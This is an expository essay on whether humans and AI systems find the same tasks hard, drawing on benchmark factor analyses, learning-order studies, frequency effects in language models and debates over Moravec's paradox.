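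The theorem counts only distinct checks, not the time or computation each check needs. Goldblum and colleagues summarise related theorems about learning from examples. Across all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen. For every learner, there is also a problem on which it will very probably do badly, even though some other learner gets everything right.

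The usual reply is that real-world problems are not an even sample of all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that if every possible problem were equally likely, training data would be useless as evidence about anything outside it. Goldblum and colleagues add that nearly all possible datasets are patternless. Fewer than one in 500 bit strings can be compressed by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets usually compress well.

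Neural networks appear to be biased towards simple patterns even outside the domains they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks built for vision. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before training.

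In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) accepts that real problems are unevenly distributed but argues that this alone does not show which algorithms will perform well. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times how well the algorithm does on it. An uneven distribution therefore helps an algorithm only if the algorithm suits the problems that occur often.

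Two designs should find the same things hard to the extent that they use the same regularities. For example, a brain and an image-recognition network can both use the fact that neighbouring points in a picture usually belong to the same object. A multiplication circuit has no use for that fact, so the structure of the visible world gives no reason to expect its order of difficulty to match theirs.

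### One factor in benchmark scores

AI systems that do well on one benchmark (a standard test) tend to do well on others, which seems at first to confirm that difficulty is shared. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the largest component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in the scores of 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, on 12 benchmarks. Both analyses took their scores from the same public leaderboard, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmations.

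The general factor partly reflects progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date predicted about half the variation in the factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and notes that including models from many different years raises such figures.

A second analysis by the same research group, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a weaker general factor, which explained about half of the variance, and a second dimension of borderline significance. Models that scored high on this dimension were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions on a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.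 Even language models of similar general ability can therefore do poorly on different benchmarks.

More importantly, a general factor ranks systems, not tasks. Response curves can cross, as they did for the riddle and the calculation, so systems described by one factor can still differ on which tasks are harder. Systems can also share an ordering of tasks without a general factor. If three models scored 80%, 82% and 81% on a puzzle test and 41%, 40% and 42% on a science exam, all three would find the exam harder, but the correlation between the tests would be −0.5.

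Factor analysis usually starts by discarding the information about which tests are harder. Zhu did this through the normal step of rescaling every benchmark to have the same average. Subtracting 30 points from every model's score on one benchmark would therefore have made that benchmark look much harder without changing the general factor.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to testing for a shared ordering of tasks. They fitted curves of the same form as the two-parameter model, giving each of 179 language models one capability number and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty and a slope. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. One difficulty per benchmark is therefore a fair approximation for language models, although the differing slopes still let strong and weak models rank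 the benchmarks differently. The prediction errors varied by developer. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a software benchmark and lower than predicted on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark.

The approximation fails when people take the same tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to a similar statistical model. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models show the reverse. No single scale can produce both orderings, so the analysis needed four separate skills. It still relied on extra assumptions because only 6% of the possible scores were available.

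Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong general factor among language models. In the same study, they compared how 10 models and a small group of people did across three psychological tests under various conditions. Eight of the models had near-zero or negative rank correlations with people. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as the typical agreement between two people (0.787). Language models can therefore share a general factor even when they show little or no agreement with humans.

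### The order in which networks learn

Training provides a more direct test, because researchers can see what a network learns first. In the classic study, *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained three kinds of image network on a large collection of labelled photographs: 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of the older and weaker AlexNet, and 6 of DenseNet. Each copy started from different random settings. At many points in training, they recorded what share of the copies labelled each picture correctly, then averaged each picture's shares to score how early it was learned.

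Two groups of ResNet-50 copies learned the pictures in almost exactly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, although AlexNet made nearly twice as many errors by the end of training. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

A further experiment counts against the idea that the order comes from the pictures themselves, though the evidence above seems to support it strongly. Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers and is not a neural network, on a set of small photographs. The order in which it learned them correlated at only 0.35 with a neural network's. Low accuracy doesn't seem to explain the weak correlation, because when the researchers gave AdaBoost better inputs, taken from inside a trained network,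 its accuracy rose dramatically and the correlation fell to 0.05.

Copies of one network did not always learn examples in the same order, either. The order differed for artificial images of striped patches and for photographs with randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Hacohen and colleagues conclude that the shared order comes only from the combination of neural networks and natural data.

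All of these pictures belong to one family of tasks. Liu and colleagues studied a wider range of abilities in language models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Copying text came first, followed by simple changes to words, then grammatical forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning were among the last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlations of their orderings ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

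The result depends on what counts as having learned a task. It holds if every model must reach the same accuracy, but the correlations drop substantially if a model only has to reach a given fraction of its own best score. Liu and colleagues reasonably object to the second definition because a poor model can reach most of its low best score very early without being able to do the task. Still, a fixed accuracy threshold mixes learning difficulty with failure rate, because the tasks that a model never masters all tie for last place.

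The order is also not obviously human. The models could put words in capitals before they could reliably produce plurals and "-ing" forms, whereas children use both forms in speech years before they learn to write capital letters. A child hears words and a language model processes written text, so the same skill can come early for one and late for the other.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares three kinds of language model trained on the same text in the same order: a transformer, which is the standard design, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, whatever their design. In all of the models, these probabilities first matched how common each word was, then how often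 it followed the previous word, and then how often it followed longer and longer sequences of words.

### Shared data and shared methods

The main objection to this evidence is that the systems are not independent. Nearly all of them are neural networks that learn by small adjustments to reduce their errors, and the language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing. Their agreement might come mostly from these similarities rather than from the structure of the tasks.

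Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence that task structure determines difficulty if the systems share data and methods. As a made-up example, suppose two such systems would agree with 90% probability if task structure fixed the order of difficulty, and with 80% probability if it didn't. Someone who began with 50% confidence that task structure fixes the order should move to only 53% after seeing them agree. If the systems were independent, and would agree only 10% of the time when task structure didn't fix the order, the same observation should raise that confidence to 90%.

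Shared training data could lead different designs to learn skills in the same order in several ways. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists competing explanations for the order in which models acquire skills. One is that they first learn the skills that appear most often in their training data. Another is that some skills are prerequisites for others, which could be due to the tasks themselves rather than the text. The phases that Michaelov and colleagues observed fit the frequency explanation well, because word frequency, common word sequences and similarity of meaning together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

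Shared data can't fully explain the agreement, however. Two of the models in Liu and colleagues' study, Amber and Crystal, came from the same project but trained on very different mixtures, one mostly ordinary language and the other weighted towards computer code. The orders in which they learned still correlated at 0.87. AdaBoost, by contrast, trained on the same photographs as a neural network but learned them in a different order. This suggests that a shared learning method explains much of the agreement, at least for images. The AdaBoost result also weakens the argument from task structure, since AdaBoost and the neural network had the same task.

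We could infer more about people from agreement among neural networks if brains learn in a similar way. The AI researcher Ege Erdil has argued that brains and artificial networks share important principles, but the experiments above did not test brains.

The general factor in benchmark scores might also arise because developers share goals. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, where abilities are unrelated but developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats the gap between Claude's strength on agentic tasks and its weakness in mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world. If the contingent explanation is right, a large general factor could appear even if the tasks had no structure in common.

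Better evidence would come from pairs of systems that share neither data nor methods. For example, a person and a chess engine that learned only from games against itself can attempt the same chess problems, and a mathematician and a theorem prover can attempt the same theorems. But such AI systems usually share only one kind of task with people. Comparing people with a chess engine can show whether both find the same chess problems hard, but not whether both find chess harder than recognising a cat.

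## Why different designs might disagree

Two solvers can agree on which chess problems are hard and still disagree on whether chess is harder than recognising a cat. A simple cost model shows how. Suppose every task consists of operations of a few kinds. The cost of a task to a particular solver is then

cost = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …

where each n is the number of operations of one kind that the task needs, and each c is what one such operation costs that solver.

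In an invented example, one task needs 100 arithmetic steps and another needs 20 visual searches, such as spotting a red dot among blue ones. A person takes 2 seconds per arithmetic step and 0.2 seconds per search. A language model that can process images writes 1 token per arithmetic step and 50 per search.

| Task | Cost to the person | Cost to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 arithmetic steps | 100 × 2 = 200 seconds | 100 × 1 = 100 tokens |
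| 20 visual searches | 20 × 0.2 = 4 seconds | 20 × 50 = 1,000 tokens |

The arithmetic is harder for the person and the searching is harder for the model. But doubling either task doubles the work for both, so 200 arithmetic steps are harder than 100 for both, and 40 searches are harder than 20. Their difficulty rankings differ only in how arithmetic compares with searching.

Which task is harder depends only on how much effort a solver's arithmetic steps take relative to its searches. The arithmetic task is harder if an arithmetic step takes more than a fifth as much effort as a search. An arithmetic step takes the person ten times as much effort as a search and the model a fiftieth as much, so the arithmetic task is harder for the person and the other task is harder for the model.

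If one task needs far more steps than another, both systems can find it harder even when they differ in how much time or how many tokens each step takes. If the second task needed 5,000 searches, it would take the person 1,000 seconds and the model 250,000 tokens, and both would find it harder than the arithmetic. A task that needs more operations of every kind than another can't be the easier one, however much time or how many tokens each operation takes.

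Failure rates work in a similar way. If each step fails independently with probability e, a solver completes n steps without error with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose the person makes an error on 0.5% of arithmetic steps and 0.1% of searches, while the model makes an error on 0.01% of arithmetic steps and 5% of searches. The person then succeeds at the arithmetic task 61% of the time and the search task 98% of the time, while the model succeeds at the arithmetic task 99% of the time and the search task 36% of the time.

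### Three limits on human minds

How hard each step is for people depends partly on the conditions under which they have to think. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication.

A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to someone talking without a break for over 5,000 years. Because people have so little data, they depend on what Griffiths calls inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. For example, people could not have survived if they had needed to see thousands of tigers before they could recognise one. A system with plenty of data has less need of such biases, so how hard it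 finds a task to learn should depend less on whether the task suits those biases.

Human computation is limited because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. Griffiths illustrates the effects of this limit with the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little pattern, and Griffiths describes them as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but a short booklet can explain their method. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side first.

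This means that step costs can also affect which operations a solver performs. Griffiths describes a theory called rational metareasoning, in which a thinker chooses the computation c that gives the highest value of

expected benefit of the best action found by c − cost of c

Suppose a quick method earns 8 points on average and a careful one earns 10. If we subtract 1 and 5 points for the effort they take a person, 7 and 5 remain, so the person should use the quick method. If we subtract only 0.1 and 0.5 for a machine, 7.9 and 9.5 remain, so the machine should use the careful one. The person will then fail on the items where the quick method goes wrong, while the machine may not find those items any harder than the rest.

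People need shortcuts partly because their working memory is small. *Less is More* (2025) attributes this limit to the brain's limited energy supply. In an interview with Griffiths on Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll suggests that a human brain capable of arbitrarily good arithmetic might be worse at things that matter more for survival. This is a conjecture, but evolution may have left arithmetic laborious for people, despite its usefulness, because making it easier would have weakened more important abilities.

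The third limit is that people can't copy what they know directly into each other's heads, so they have to teach, talk and write. An engineer can train one machine and copy the result to a thousand others, so a skill that is hard for the first machine to learn poses almost no difficulty for the rest.

An emulation would escape some of these limits. Its owner could copy it after it had learned a skill, or run it faster than real time to give it more practice in a year. But its working memory would be as small as the original person's.

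Conversely, a machine that is nothing like a brain might face all three limits. Griffiths's example is a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow radio link to Earth. It might need to learn quickly and use shortcuts, as people do. These limits could therefore partly explain why people find some tasks harder than others, and a machine could share that part of the pattern without a brain-like structure.

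### The training goal

How hard a task is for a language model depends a lot on the model's training. Developers train these models mostly to predict the next word of Internet text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore expected the models to do better on tasks that are common in that text than on rare ones, even when both require the same procedure.

One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The same method decodes all 25 possible shifts, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, decoded at least half of the messages at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common. At every other shift, its accuracy was below 3%.

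A person decoding by hand would probably find different shifts hard. Someone who counts along the alphabet can go in whichever direction is shorter, so a shift of 13 should take the longest. McCoy and colleagues did not test people, so this is only a deduction from the counting method.

The content of the message also made a difference. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

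P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a likelihood, P(input | output), of zero, so it would not matter how common the answer was. A language model's likelihoods are only approximate. Suppose it gives the correct sentence a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in text. The odds then favour the wrong sentence by about 11 to 1. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as replacing "their names were chanted" in one message with the more common "their names were changed".

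These effects can even change the order of difficulty within a task family. Under the cost model, counting 30 words should be slightly harder than counting 29. But language models were often unusually accurate on multiples of ten, which are common in text. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text (absolute rank correlation 0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). The same step can therefore be harder or easier for the same solver depending on how familiar the material is.

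Rare words have a similar effect on how well models handle grammar. In one test of passive sentences in *FreqBLiMP* (2026), the average accuracy of six language models fell from 91.4% to 76.2% when very rare words replaced common ones. Part of the drop may come from uncertainty about how a rare verb behaves rather than failure to apply the grammatical rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research by Niu and colleagues in which the parts of a language model that copy earlier text also worked less well on rare tokens, although copying follows the same rule for every token.

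Common tasks might also be easier for reasons other than their frequency, so it helps to control frequency directly. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) invented new tasks, mixed them into training text at chosen frequencies, and trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on that text. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

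They explain this with a simplified network that has room for N features. The network does best overall by keeping the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose 95% of the training examples come from one task and 5% from another, and each task has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the examples. A network with room for four features will learn only the common task, because even that task's fourth feature has a utility of 0.059, compared with 0.05 for the rare task's best feature. A network with room for five will start to learn the rare task, because the common task's fifth feature has a utility of only 0.038. A small model can therefore fail to learn a rare task that a larger model learns from the same data.

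How often a task appears in text can make a language model's difficulty ordering more like the human one or less like it. People often write about things they do often, so many tasks are familiar to both people and models. The shift-by-13 cipher is an exception, since it is common online but few people ever decode it by hand. McCoy and colleagues note that people also do better on tasks they have practised, but suspect that frequency affects people less because they can apply one procedure to every version of a task.

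### How step costs change

Reasoning models still depend on frequency, but less. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But on five pairs of common and rare tasks, it scored about the same on both.

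Some of that apparent equality came from scores too close to 100% to show a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. There was a similar gap in tokens for shift ciphers, but not for the other three pairs of tasks.

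Instructions can also make rare tasks easier. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts describing a strategy improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because the prompts explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other.

Programming shows a much larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar material. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five language models on the same 80 problems in Python and in five obscure languages, which have 340 to over 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. The best models solved every problem in Python, but none solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages. These languages are also awkward by design, so rarity is not the only reason for the gap. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The ciphers are a cleaner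 test of rarity, since a shift of 12 is no more complex than a shift of 13.

Much of this difficulty went away when the models had better tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), AI agents could edit files and run code freely while they worked on the problems in four of the languages. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems when it could write Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, but only 29 when the researchers forbade this. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed, then succeeded with a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes. The second solution was 13 times as long, but the agent had worked in Python, where each step was easier.

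A written description of the strategy was not enough for weaker agents. It left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 out of 80 Brainfuck problems solved, but a library of Python helper code raised its score to 64.

Tools also changed which languages were hardest. In the earlier study, which didn't use tools, none of the five models solved any Whitespace problems, and the best scores were in Befunge-98, a language whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. When agents had tools, all six did at least as well in Whitespace as in any other language. The two studies tested mostly different models, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were in both, so the order of difficulty can change a great deal without any change to the underlying design.

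### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI and human abilities to remain very different. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves like us on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same mechanisms. By these definitions, a faithful emulation of a human brain would be familiar in both ways, and a chatbot that passes for a person in conversation only outwardly.

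They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have yet met, stranger even than the octopus, which has to find food and move around the natural world as we do. They expect AI systems to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and sometimes to make mistakes that hardly any human would make. They also warn against reading too much into such mistakes. An image classifier that labels a strawberry as a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show.

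Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that any single scale of intelligence must be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. Suppose a person scores 90 on vision and 20 on arithmetic, while a machine scores 30 and 100. If the two skills count equally, the machine averages 65 and the person 55. If vision counts double, the person averages about 67 and the machine 53.

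This objection has less force against difficulty orderings. In the example, vision is easier for the person and arithmetic is easier for the machine, whatever weights anyone chooses. But the problem returns when researchers compare whole capabilities instead of a named set of items. Whether "vision" is harder than "arithmetic" depends on which pictures and sums they test, and no selection is uniquely correct either.

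An arbitrary scale can still make good predictions. A consumer price index depends on which goods someone chooses to include, but it is useful as long as most prices rise together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, saying that a single scale loses a huge amount of information only to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. The strong general factor in language models' benchmark scores suggests that many of these correlations are not weak.

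The obscure programming languages provide a further test because they are so unlike ordinary programming work. Sharma and colleagues tested six agents in these languages. The agents' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests more ordinary computer tasks, and 0.60 with their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems. A rough common scale thus predicted much of the order, though six agents are a small sample. It predicted Kimi K2.5's performance poorly. Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on another coding benchmark (83.9% and 84.7%), but it scored 11.3% in the obscure languages, compared with 86.9% for Opus.

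A single score can be useful when measuring people. A John Murray Press book summary lists education, income and life expectancy among the outcomes related to IQ scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, however, that such correlations hold at best within one species, and that a language model with a high IQ score may lack the other abilities that people with high scores usually have.

A common scale works less well when it has to cover both people and language models. The statistical analysis of both groups on the same tests needed four scales, so relying on one to compare brain-like and non-brain designs would be risky.

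### Measuring the step costs

The cost model shows that solvers can rank problems differently by difficulty, but it can't predict how their rankings will differ unless we know how much effort each step takes. Without that information, it fits any result. If a solver finds the 20 searches harder than the 100 arithmetic steps, the explanation is that each search takes more than five times as much effort as an arithmetic step. If it finds the searches easier, the explanation is that each takes less than five times as much.

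To make a real prediction, a researcher would have to measure how many seconds or tokens each kind of step takes on simple tasks, then use those figures to predict results on new tasks. With the invented figures from the first example, a task of 50 arithmetic steps and 50 searches should take the person 110 seconds and the model 2,550 tokens. It should be the hardest of the three tasks for the model but fall between the other two for the person. If the person also found it the hardest, the prediction would have failed, perhaps because switching between arithmetic and searching takes extra time.

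McCoy and colleagues did something similar when they counted how often each cipher shift appears in a large collection of web text. The counts gave them an expected order of difficulty that did not depend on the models' scores. This order was only a rough guide, since Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, and a model that can run a decoding program should decode all 25 shifts about equally well.

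Researchers could find the step costs of a faithful emulation by measuring people, because the emulation would by definition have the same ones. They have nothing to measure for a design that nobody has built. If they knew only that the design would not resemble a brain, they could not use the cost model to predict whether it would find multiplication or cat recognition harder.

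## Moravec's paradox and the order in which capabilities arrived

Forecasters seldom have measurements of how many steps a task takes, so many rely on a rule of thumb called Moravec's paradox. It comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) quotes the key sentence, in which Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to bring them up to the level of a one-year-old in perception and mobility.

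People now often use "Moravec's paradox" for a much stronger claim, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. If that held across all tasks, the rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would be near −1. Moravec only compared one small group of tasks with another, as things stood in 1988. His claim would still be true if thousands of other tasks had the same order of difficulty for people and machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes a more moderate claim, that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI correlate weakly at best.

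All these versions tend to compare the difficulty of performing a task with the difficulty of building a system that performs it well. When people call checkers hard, they mean that it takes effort or that they often lose. Moravec called perception hard for computers, meaning that nobody could build a system that did it well.

### Computing power and self-knowledge

Moravec came to the idea by trying to make computers see. In the early 1970s he worked on stereoscopic vision, which judges distance by comparing two images. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even this in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

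Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the computing power of human vision and calculation in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching one retina takes about 1,000 MIPS. A person doing a general calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or one instruction per second.

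From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers used computers that ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). These computers could calculate over a million times faster than a person, but had a thousandth of the power needed to match a retina. Moravec thought that computers had the same potential at every task and that this contrast arose because people are better at some tasks than others. He pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He pictured growing computer power as a flood that would cover the lowest ground first.

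On this view, the reversal comes partly from counting a capability as having arrived only when a machine matches people at it. This standard is highest where people are best. A machine that was equally good at everything as it improved would still overtake people at arithmetic long before it overtook them at catching a ball.

Engineers also underestimated perception because they never noticed themselves doing it. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT began building a robot that could stack children's blocks, using a mechanical hand and a television camera. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, Minsky (1986) writes that they and their students had to write hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, some recognised the robot's own hand, and others checked that each planned move had happened. Even the rule against reusing a block that was already part of the tower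 turned out to be complicated. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

This explains why people were surprised that perception was difficult, but it is a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for machines. People are equally unaware of how they blink when something flies at their eyes, yet an engineer could copy that reflex with a sensor and a motor.

### The evolutionary explanation

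Moravec's explanation for why people are so good at perception is that evolution has had a long time to work on it. As an argument, it runs:

1. Natural selection gradually improves useful skills, so it has improved old skills more than new ones.
2. Perception and movement have up to a billion years of evolution behind them, and abstract thought perhaps less than 100,000 years.
3. The brain therefore has much better machinery for perception and movement than for abstract thought.
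4. Good machinery makes a skill feel effortless, but is hard for engineers to reproduce.

If the premises are true, skills that feel effortless should be hard to build, but skills that take effort won't necessarily be easy to build. Even when the brain is poorly suited to a task, there may be no better method, or engineers may not find it.

The explanation also makes the difference between people and machines look smaller. Perception took far longer to evolve than abstract thought, and engineers took longer to build machines that recognise cats than machines that multiply. The order of difficulty is therefore roughly the same for evolution and engineering in this example. It reverses only when we compare the effort a task takes a person with the work of building a machine to do it.

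Time spent is only a rough measure of difficulty, though, because abstract thought may have needed the older skills as a foundation. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepts this in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), and suggests that language and reason may be relatively easy to achieve if the neural foundation is solid. Narayanan goes further and doubts that "abstract" reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could learn without the rest. Early reasoning programs worked in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, but failed on real problems that required common sense.

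### The genome and what evolution could tune

Age can't be the whole explanation. Erdil points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's revision starts from the size of the genome.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would give 750 megabytes uncompressed. Even using the larger figure, the synapse strengths would take up over 130,000 times as much space as the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at a factor of at least a million.

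Erdil concludes that evolution could only shape the brain's architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts, not set its connections individually, and that each person has to learn the rest. Erdil also estimates that this learning takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds. The estimate assumes that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second and that each firing counts as roughly one arithmetic operation, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the whole brain.

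Erdil estimates that leading AI systems in 2024 already used at least this much computation and far more data. People were still better at some things, so the brain must have better algorithms for them. Evolution would have improved the brain's algorithms most for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but a good communicator gains little in a species where everyone else is bad at it. Evolution has had much less time to improve the general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees.

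Zador also starts from the genome's limited capacity but concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. A genome can't list every connection in a brain, but it can hold compact rules for wiring one. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Mice raised by foster mothers of a closely related species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* adds that evolution favours animals with as much ability as possible at birth. It describes evolution as an outer loop that sets the starting point for an inner loop of learning.

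The genome is therefore too small to store a copy of the adult brain, but it could still encode a lot of useful wiring. Erdil and Zador may disagree less about people than about other animals, since Zador accepts that people spend more time learning than perhaps any other species. If Erdil is right, copying the brain's architecture and learning rules might be enough to make perception much easier for brain-inspired systems to learn. If much of the advantage is in the inherited wiring, engineers would have to copy that too. An emulation of an adult brain would include the architecture, the learning rules and the wiring.

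### The gap between the median and the best

Erdil argues that old skills also look easy because evolution has brought nearly everyone to a similar level in them, and people judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest. For example, one mathematician's research could easily be ten times as productive as another's for genetic reasons, but we would not expect one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's.

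This suggests that a researcher could predict the order in which AI will automate tasks by measuring, for each task, the gap between the median person and the best people after the same amount of training. The wider the gap, the earlier AI should automate the task. Erdil treats this as one signal among many and warns that it doesn't always work well.

The size of the gap between the median person and the best depends on how skill is measured. Suppose the median person types 40 words a minute and the best typist 160, while the median person crosses a room without stumbling 99.9% of the time and the best walker 99.99%. The best typist is four times as fast as the median, while the two walkers' success rates are almost identical. But the median walker stumbles ten times as often as the best, so measured by failure rate, the gap is wider for walking than for typing. People can look equally good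 at a skill that nearly everyone has mastered simply because their success rates are all close to 100%.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's ideas to over 19,000 work tasks from a US government database. Three language models rated the tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much the work depends on know-how that is hard to put into words, and how large the brain's algorithmic advantage is. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

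These results fit Erdil's predictions but are weak evidence for them. Schaal used language models' estimates of how much people vary rather than measurements of people, and acknowledges that examples in the instructions may have influenced the ratings. The finished index correlated at 0.72 with an earlier one produced by GPT-4 and human raters, but both indices consist of ratings rather than records of what AI has automated.

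### Memorable tasks and forgettable ones

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking of the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
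| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left, and nobody remarks on it. Serious researchers tend to avoid the tasks in the bottom right because they make so little progress on them. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and can't predict what will be easy or hard for AI.

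Everyone else may also remember the differences between people and computers better than the similarities, because the differences make better stories. People talk about a computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up a pawn, and rarely about single-digit sums, which both people and computers find easy.

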